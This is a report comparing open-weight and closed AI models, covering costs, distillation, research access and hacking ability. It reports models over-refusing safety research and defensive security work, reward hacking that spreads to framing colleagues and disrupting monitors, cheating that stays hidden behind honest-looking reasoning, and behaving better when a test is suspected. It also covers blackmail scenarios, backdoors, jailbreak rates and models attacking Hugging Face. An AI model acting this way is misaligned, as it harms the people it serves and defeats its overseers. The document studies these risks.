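- **Lindy**, an AI startup with about 25 employees, moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, says in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and that the AI bill had been larger than the payroll. An American company hosts the model. Crivello would go back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder.
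- **AT&T** processes 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026).
- **Tinder** expected in January to spend $1 million on AI in 2026. By July its spending had reached a rate of $10 million a year, and it has started sending some users' requests to open models.
- **Smartsheet**, which makes software for managing work, has tried open models but still mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon.

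AT&T also says that open-weight models cut its operating spending by 80%, according to *Les entreprises se tournent vers l'IA open source pour gagner en flexibilité*. That figure probably covers only the tasks that moved. If 40% of the work moved and all the work had cost about the same, even free models would have cut the total AI bill by only 40%. Executives have more reason to talk about a saving than about a failed trial, so published cases are likely to make switching look easier than it is.

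A company that pays less per token may not have a smaller bill. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, so customers would spend about the same in total and get more AI for their money. *State of AI* (2026) found a much weaker relationship on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But it compared different models, and the expensive ones were often better.

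### When renting hardware pays

Most companies that use an open model can buy it as a service from a hosting company. They can also rent chips and run it themselves, but then they pay for the chips even when nobody is using the model.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how the cost of running an open-weight model changes with the rate of requests. Running Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, on two NVIDIA H100 chips cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second. At 25 requests a second, the cost on the same chips was $0.87. Many public cost calculators don't account for this difference because their estimates are based on chips that are always busy.

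Suppose a company wants to sort and answer simple customer emails, and a small open-weight model does this as well as the closed model it now uses. The example makes these assumptions:

- Each request has 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, as in Patil's tests, and the model runs as fast as Mixtral did.
- Two H100s run all month (730 hours) at $2.74 an hour each, the price on actual rentals in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). They cost $4,000.
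- An engineer who costs $16,000 a month spends half their time on the system, which adds $8,000.
- A guard model runs on a third chip, for $2,000.
- The closed model costs the same as Grok 4.5 did in July. Since two-thirds of the tokens are input, this comes to $3.33 per million tokens.

The break-even volume is the open model's monthly cost divided by the closed model's price per token. Here that is $14,000 divided by $3.33 per million tokens, or 4.2 billion tokens a month.

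| Costs included | Monthly cost | Break-even against Grok 4.5 | Break-even against Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chips | $4,000 | 1.2 billion tokens | 0.3 billion |
| Chips and engineer | $12,000 | 3.6 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Chips, engineer and guard model | $14,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Leaving out staff and safety costs makes the break-even volume appear less than a third of its actual level. At 4.2 billion tokens a month, the company handles about two requests a second and uses 12% of its two main chips' capacity. If it assumed the chips were always fully used, it would estimate their cost at $0.11 per million tokens and conclude that renting was a bargain at almost any volume.

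AT&T processes 4.2 billion tokens in less than two and a half hours, more than many small companies will ever need in a month. Buying a cheap graphics card doesn't necessarily save these companies money. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that at a million tokens a day, one card could take 24 years (8,772 days) to pay for itself compared with a closed service. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take about ten months.

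The break-even also depends on the price of chips. Patil's cloud provider charged $6.98 an hour for each H100, which would raise the break-even against Grok 4.5 to 7.0 billion tokens. The largest models also need many more chips. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that Kimi K2 needs 16 chips, costing $240,000 in total, and Kimi K3 is much larger.

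For most companies, the better comparison is with the price of using a hosting company. At the average open-model price that Nagle and Yue found, 4.2 billion tokens would cost $966. Counting only chip rental, the company in the example would have to process about 17 billion tokens a month to beat that price, enough to keep its two main chips half busy day and night. Open weights therefore save most companies money by letting hosts compete. Running the model itself makes sense for a company mainly if it has a very large, steady workload or data it cannot send to anyone else.

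### Why many customers still pay more

After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63–88% less than comparable closed ones. They could not determine why, but they list possible reasons. Some are sensible, such as quality that benchmarks miss or the work of rewriting instructions for a different model. Others are mistakes, such as some buyers' belief that a Chinese model running on their own machines will send their data to China.

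Taboga points out that customers of a closed service also get tools, search, enough chips to answer quickly, and promises about security and uptime. Publishing the weights provides none of these. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects predicts that the best closed developers will always offer the most intelligence at a given cost, because they can design the model, tools and hardware to work together. The prices of GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5 make it doubtful that this will always be true, at least for customers who can accept a slightly weaker model.

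Liability matters most to banks, hospitals and public bodies. They may need a supplier that will sign a contract and compensate them if something goes wrong, which nobody offers with a downloaded model. A large hosting company might, though it may charge for the extra risk. Buyers also have to decide which models their customers will accept. The chief technology officer of Tanium, a cybersecurity company, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tend to perform better, but that she did not know whether Tanium should offer them to its customers.

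Price comparisons can easily leave out the cost of safety work. A closed developer spreads this cost over all its customers, while each user of open weights may have to pay it separately. At Nagle and Yue's average prices, switching to an open model saves $1.63 per million tokens. A company would have to use about 1.2 billion tokens a month for that saving to cover one $2,000 chip running a guard model.

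Many companies can spend less than this, for instance by renting a chip for an hour a day or choosing a host that includes a filter. A company with a sensitive product, such as a chatbot for teenagers, needs its own checks even if it uses a closed model. A company that skips the safety work altogether appears to save the most money, but any harm its product causes falls on other people.

### Who pays for the original training

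DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for its V3 base model, and about $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. These figures exclude the cost of earlier research, and some analysts doubt them. Estimates for other leading models of the time were much higher, at $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1, also an open-weight model.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot easily recover such sums by selling access. Other hosts can offer the same model without having paid to train it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. If the developer could still make a profit of $0.10 per million tokens, it would have to sell 56 trillion tokens to earn back DeepSeek's $5.6 million, about as many as all of OpenRouter's customers used in a week in July 2026. Earning back $170 million would take 1,700 trillion tokens,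 or 29 weeks of use at that rate.

Distillation may shift part of the training cost to closed developers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which has neither confirmed nor denied training Kimi K3 on such data. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million, all 16 million would have cost $800,000. That would have covered the cost of running Claude for those exchanges but very little of the cost of training it.

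Distillation makes it harder for a closed developer to recover the money it has already spent on training, because the copy competes with the original. If closed developers expect this, they may invest less in new models, and the companies that distil from them would eventually have less to copy.

Taboga doubts that distillation transfers everything. A model that imitates another learns from situations the original encountered, and may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of departing from the original's path at each step, it will depart in about 10% of ten-step tasks but 87% of 200-step tasks. Developers of closed models can also hide the model's reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. He concludes that nobody yet knows how well these limits protect closed developers.

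The July letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve models and asks governments to deal with unlawful copying separately. Other developers distil from open models too, as Ai2 did with Alibaba's Qwen.

### Whether free release can last

Companies usually give weights away to sell something else. NVIDIA sells chips, and Alibaba has a cloud business and many other products. Moonshot charges for its own service, which was earning about $300 million a year by June 2026. Taboga compares them to the companies that profited from open-source software in the 1990s and later, such as Microsoft, which came to support the free Linux operating system on its cloud. But volunteers wrote much of that software, whereas training a leading model takes a lot of capital.

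Open-weight developers with little else to sell are more exposed to competition from new free models. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open-weight models but have large businesses elsewhere, lost about 1%. Other news affected markets that week, so the release may not explain all of the difference, but the pattern fits the idea that an open-weight developer can lose customers to the next free model as easily as a closed-model developer can.

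Government support may help companies keep releasing free models. China supports its AI companies through state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers for computing power. However, Taboga warns against assuming that any particular model is cheap because of subsidies.

A company that releases open weights can later stop. Meta released the Llama models for years, then moved away from open weights before returning to them in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. In the meantime, companies that had built products on Llama had to look elsewhere for a better model. As long as free releases continue, customers of closed models also benefit. In The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, conference speakers credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their bills.

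## Whether access to weights helps outsiders find and fix safety problems

Supporters of open weights expect them to make AI cheaper, and also safer because anyone can examine a published model. Open weights will improve safety only if outsiders find faults that they could not find through a closed service, and if somebody can fix them. The evidence is much better for finding faults than for fixing them.

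### What researchers can do with weights

A customer of a closed model sends it text and gets text back. A researcher with the weights can also read the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing the text. If a certain pattern appears whenever the model seems to identify a prompt as a test, the researcher can remove the pattern and see whether the model behaves differently, which helps show whether the pattern causes the behaviour or only accompanies it.

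Downloaded weights also stay the same. If a closed developer updates or withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat earlier experiments on it. Old versions are useful for comparison too. Bharadwaj summarises a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that newer open-weight models more often mention that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are. The researchers could compare two versions of Olmo that differ only in some extra training.

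Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked at what researchers actually do with this access. They collected 258 papers that used open models in ways that require weights, and 137 that used closed models. With closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Of the eight uses that Miller and colleagues identified, prompting was the only one for which weights made no difference:

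| Do researchers need the weights? | Uses |
|---|---|
| Always | Further pretraining, compressing a model, combining models, modifying a model, measuring how it runs on different hardware |
| Mostly | Fine-tuning, examining the model's internals |
| No | Prompting |

The count doesn't show what share of research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues looked for papers that did. Several uses that always need weights, such as compression, have little to do with safety. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals matter more for safety, and a closed developer could offer both through its own service. Some offer limited versions, but Miller and colleagues think companies have good commercial reasons not to go further, since fuller access could expose their trade secrets.

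### Two attempts to repeat Anthropic's results

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learn to cheat in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Outsiders could not repeat this on Claude, because they had neither its weights nor the details of its training. In March 2026 a team at AISI published an attempt using four models that anyone can download: two sizes of Olmo 3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It worked as follows:

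1. The team prepared programming problems with three loopholes, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. One trick was to end the program before a test could fail.
2. It told the models about the loopholes. In some runs the prompt described them and asked the model not to use them. In others, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them.
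3. It trained the models by rewarding them for passing the tests.
4. It gave them six tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. For comparison, it did the same with models trained on problems that had no loopholes.

All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the loopholes. When only the documents described them, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither gpt-oss model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved.

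| Model and run | Average of the six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Cheating spread, but much less consistently than in Anthropic's experiment. In the first 7B run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The rise over the comparison model was clear for the 32B model but less clear for the 7B model, whose comparison model had also become slightly worse.

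These results suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to Anthropic's methods and that some models are much more prone to it than others. They don't settle whether Anthropic was right about Claude, because the models and the training were different. The gpt-oss models may have been less prone to the problem because OpenAI had already trained them to behave well. The team had to start from those finished models because OpenAI didn't publish earlier versions, whereas Ai2 publishes Olmo as it was before that kind of training.

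The team also published its own models, which soon helped another researcher follow up on one of AISI's observations. AISI had noticed that some models wrote out an honest attempt at a problem and then cheated anyway. The researcher deleted one published model's written reasoning, and it still cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts. The reasoning apparently had little to do with the decision to cheat, which would make cheating harder to catch by reading it.

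Another AISI study tested a method that Anthropic uses on models that recognise tests. Researchers first find a direction in the activations, v, that is associated with suspecting a test. They then subtract some of it while the model is running:

h′ = h − αv

Here h stands for the activations at one point in the model, and α sets how much to subtract. If the model behaves worse afterwards, its good behaviour may have depended on detecting that it was in a test.

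In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, Joseph Bloom's team at AISI tried this kind of steering on GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in February 2026. The team used a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. Subtracting directions unrelated to tests could change the results as much as subtracting directions related to them.

Suppose, for example, that a model blackmails someone in 10% of runs, and that the figure rises to 30% when researchers subtract the test direction and to 28% when they subtract one related to cooking. Most of the increase could then come from disturbing the model, regardless of which direction is subtracted. According to gentic.news, the AISI team still believes that Anthropic probably detected real attempts to game tests, but it advises caution about safety claims that rely on this method. Nobody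 could have run the same check through Claude's ordinary service, because customers cannot alter activations there.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face also needed open weights to investigate an attack that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. Closed models blocked the analysis, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

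The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). They "refused a large part of that work", but not all of it. Anthropic partly intended these refusals. It said on 30 June that it had set its cyber filters to block some requests "that we know are likely benign", as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. Such strict filters stop more attackers but also block some defenders.

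OpenAI (2026) said the intruder was a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability, so it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses for customers.

The incident is good evidence that defenders can benefit from running a capable model on their own machines. Hugging Face could start work without negotiating with a supplier, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said its chief executive, Clem Delangue (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

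This case is weaker evidence for publishing weights to everyone. Hugging Face needed a copy it could run privately, and a developer could have supplied one under a private licence. OpenAI had a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, but it let Hugging Face join only after the incident. A closed model might have worked if Hugging Face had already belonged to the programme. Nobody has reported how accurate GLM-5.2's analysis was compared with what another model would have produced.

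The incident also doesn't show whether open weights help attackers, because the attacking models' weights were private. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". They did impair Hugging Face's analysis, but the attack came from models whose developer had switched safeguards off, so the case is a weak argument against safeguards in general.

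GLM-5.2 also could not help Hugging Face find out why OpenAI's models had behaved this way. To investigate that, outsiders needed OpenAI's cooperation.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Open-source software becomes safer when somebody reads the code, finds a flaw and writes a fix that users then install, but each of these steps is harder with model weights.

Backdoors are a good test of how well people can read weights. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. A programmer might find the line in ordinary code that checks for such a phrase, but a model's backdoor is spread over a huge list of numbers, and most methods of finding it involve running the model.

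*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a backdoor's trigger can sometimes be read from the weights alone. The method calculates a statistic from the weights and picks the most suspicious token in the model's vocabulary. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on eight others whose training penalised the signs it looks for. Those models still contained traces of the trigger, but the method ranked a different token highest. An attacker who knows the method can therefore evade it. One of the small models has 360 million weights, and GLM-5.3 has about 2,000 times as many.

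Microsoft has a scanner that works on larger models, with up to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still have a 25% chance of raising no false alarms (0.9¹³). According to the paper, the scanner is useful as one layer of protection but isn't enough to certify a large frontier model.

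Finding a fault in a model doesn't necessarily show how to fix it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model continue English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, and found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language.

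The researchers did eventually suppress the change by removing other features, so examining the model helped, but they already knew what the trigger was and what it did. Other researchers have had some success using further training to remove backdoors whose triggers they didn't know. A general tendency to cheat or deceive would probably be harder to remove than a backdoor. Training against it can also change other behaviour, so users would have to test the whole model again.

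Outsiders can find many of the faults in closed models without the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards that work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can change their filters for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make people install a fix.

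A corrected version of an open-weight model also won't fix the models that other people have already fine-tuned from the old one. Each team would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. Outdated software has a similar problem, but a software fix usually changes only a few lines of code, which are easier to check than a new set of weights.

Research on open weights may therefore mostly benefit later models. If AISI's work on Olmo helps developers design training that doesn't reward cheating, they can use that training for their next models, open or closed, but it won't change the copies of Olmo already in use.

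### Access without publication

A closed developer can let selected outsiders study or use its models without publishing them. These arrangements differ in what the outsiders can do and in who can stop them.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Study, alter and run the model for as long as they like | Nobody, once they have a copy |
| Downloads for approved researchers | Nearly the same, but they may not pass the weights on | The developer, or whoever approves the researchers |
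| Research access through the developer's servers | Whatever the developer builds in, such as reading activations or fine-tuning | The developer, at any time |
| Trusted access for defenders | Use a closed model that refuses fewer security requests | The developer, and sometimes a government |
| Work on the developer's premises | Run unreleased models, read internal records and question staff | The developer, which also sets the length of the visit |

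Approved downloads, which Özcan and colleagues favour for some risky models, can leak, as Meta's first Llama model did.

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is safer but doesn't remove the risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that access to a model's internals allows the most accurate tests, but also makes it easier for a tester to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including the weights. The paper recommends giving such access through a controlled service or on site. Attackers can also target the testers. METR, which has tested unreleased models for several companies, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

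One large advantage of private access over publication is that it can come before release. UK AISI tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it frequently refused to help with safety research, while Anthropic could still change the model.

Defenders have more to lose if their access to a model is withdrawn, because they may need it in the middle of an attack. Governments as well as developers can cut off access. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until the end of the month. A company that relied on either model for its security would have needed a substitute, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have kept working.

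After the Hugging Face attack, METR said independent investigators of such incidents need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Published weights would let them do only the first of these. OpenAI also never intended to release the prototype that took part in the attack, so its weights would have stayed private even if OpenAI had published all its finished models.

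OpenAI let three investigators work at its offices for six days, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt has argued that better access to closed models would make published weights less necessary. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice because the first data they saw had gaps. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Readers cannot check this, and another team could repeat the investigation only if OpenAI agreed.

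METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. Access to the models' weights would not have revealed these weaknesses, because the monitoring systems are separate from the models. Each company could also repair its own system without asking anyone to install an update.

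But so far these visits have involved only a few well-connected people. Nearly 90% of the open-model papers Miller and colleagues studied had university authors, and a developer is unlikely to invite hundreds of university teams to its offices. It may also hesitate to invite its critics. Private access can therefore replace open weights much more easily for a few important investigations than for ordinary research, in which a student may try something nobody had thought to approve.

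For some of that research, a developer can publish a model made for study. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover what was wrong with it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the exercise that anyone can download, with its training data. Outsiders can use it to develop ways of detecting hidden objectives, and closed developers can then try those methods on their own models. However, a method that works on the practice model may fail on a more capable closed model, and only that model's developer could check.

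## How much open weights add to misuse, and whether safer release is possible

Anyone who downloads a model, whether a student or a criminal, can experiment with it without approval. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk of publishing the model. In hacking tests, open-weight models now reach the level of the best closed ones within months. There is much less evidence that criminals have used this ability, but the evidence of harm from AI-generated sexual images of children is strong.

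### Comparing the world with and without the model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes a six-step method for judging marginal risk. They argued that earlier studies often left out part of the argument, for instance by showing that a model would give dangerous information but not checking whether a search engine would do the same. The table applies the method to a criminal group that has one stolen password at a medium-sized company and wants the company's customer database.

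| Step | What to find out | The stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and to whom? | The group uses a downloaded model to move from one machine to the next until it reaches the database |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Skilled groups already do it by hand, and some people get closed models to help |
| 3. Existing defences | What stops them now? | Software updates, alarms, and staff who notice odd behaviour |
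| 4. Added risk | What evidence is there that the model makes things worse? | Tests of what open models can do, and records of real attacks |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | The company can search for flaws with the same model, but may be slow to fix them |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | Real networks may be harder to attack than test networks |

Suppose criminal groups carry out 200 successful attacks a year without the model. With it they would carry out 260, but defenders also use the model and prevent 40 of those. The marginal risk is then 20 attacks a year. Ignoring the defenders would give 60, and counting every attack in which criminals used the model might give a far larger number.

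Kapoor and colleagues worked through two threats and judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They assessed the software threat before models could do much hacking on their own, so the fourth step needs newer evidence.

### How far open models trail in hacking tests

OpenAI looked for such evidence before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. They trained it on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and on security puzzles to improve its hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its own "High" danger level. It was slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI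 counted these results in favour of release. Both gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the frontier, so the study provides little evidence about current releases, but few developers have published anything as thorough.

In July 2026, Britain's AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses two kinds of test to measure how many months the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail closed ones.

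One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which needs a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI chose them from a larger set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. A technical person who knows little about security could do 18 of the 70, while eight normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. The other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

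The other kind is a simulated network attack. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier |
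| Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run on the network | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Average cost of a narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concludes that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Its earlier internal tests showed a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. DeepSeek did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking.

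Even so, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if each has a small chance of success, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step. The prices per task come only from tasks that both models solved every time, so they don't show what a difficult attack would cost. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other companies' machines.

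AISI lists several other limits. The simulated network has nobody defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI used fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI does not assume that open models will match later closed ones as quickly.

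That last reservation matters because the best models had improved sharply in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds that the model's hacking ability resembled that of Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. A model can be only four months behind the best models and still be much weaker if progress in those months was unusually fast.

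On the other hand, both institutes compared what the models can do, which differs from what a criminal can get them to do. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters for its capability tests, but an ordinary customer of GPT-5.5 has to get past them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests, even when testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows a weaker safeguard but does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

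Open models have improved since. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. One closed model had completed it in six of ten attempts and another in seven.

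For the fourth step of the method, a single success may matter more than the average. A criminal with a stolen password can try many companies and needs only some attempts to work. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. But on ExploitBench it never gained full control of a target, while the best closed models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

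### GLM-5.3 and a model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, after the short staged release described earlier. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out how the two models compared in Anthropic's tests:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
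|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web code | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

These differences are too small to say which model is better. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.6 completed any of the 100 tasks in the second test, so the rise from zero to 4% was a real change. An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

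GLM-5.3 thus roughly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, a shorter gap than Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. For example, the Chrome test counts only complete attacks, while the usual ExploitBench score gives credit for partial progress.

Safeguards made a larger difference than skill. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked on Claude with its normal protections. This matters for the second step of the method because it suggests that a criminal could not easily have got the same help from Claude. The same may not be true of other closed models, since Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini.

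Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to look for confirmation. Japan's AI Safety Institute provided some on 30 October, reporting that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself reported a similar improvement.

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks that drew on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. To complete those attacks, it had to move between machines, write its own tools and fix them when they failed.

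Irregular also found that when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs, the model often recalled the original code and could compare the two versions. Recall contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. Scores on well-known programs may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do against a company's private software, although much of the software that criminals attack is open-source and the model will have memorized that as well.

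### What criminals have actually done

None of these tests shows that anyone has been harmed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it, and Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. The release of GLM-5.3 gave everyone access to a model of similar ability, so it roughly tests those predictions.

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that they had been wrong. He had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, and he thought that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have led to more security incidents but no collapse.

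Later that month, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view. He still mostly holds it but is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult period in which companies have to change how they maintain software.

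A surge in disclosed flaws is poor evidence of harm from open weights. Defenders also find flaws, and the organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000. Several more things also have to happen before a disclosed flaw hurts anyone. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from Firefox users. An attacker would still have to get people with out-of-date browsers to visit the page.

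The lack of known attacks is not very reassuring either, because open models leave so little trace. When criminals use a closed model, its developer may notice and publish a report. Anthropic did this in November 2025, after a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Nobody keeps comparable records for a downloaded model. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 30 attacks, and investigators had a 2% chance of identifying the model each time, there would be a 55% chance that they had never identified it (0.98³⁰). Documented cases therefore overstate the misuse of closed models relative to open ones.

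For text models, researchers have more evidence of preparation for misuse than of misuse itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have published thousands of versions of open text models with the safeguards disabled, and that researchers have found some built specifically for malicious tasks. People also want models without safeguards for writing fiction or for legitimate security work, and the number of models doesn't show how many crimes people have committed with them.

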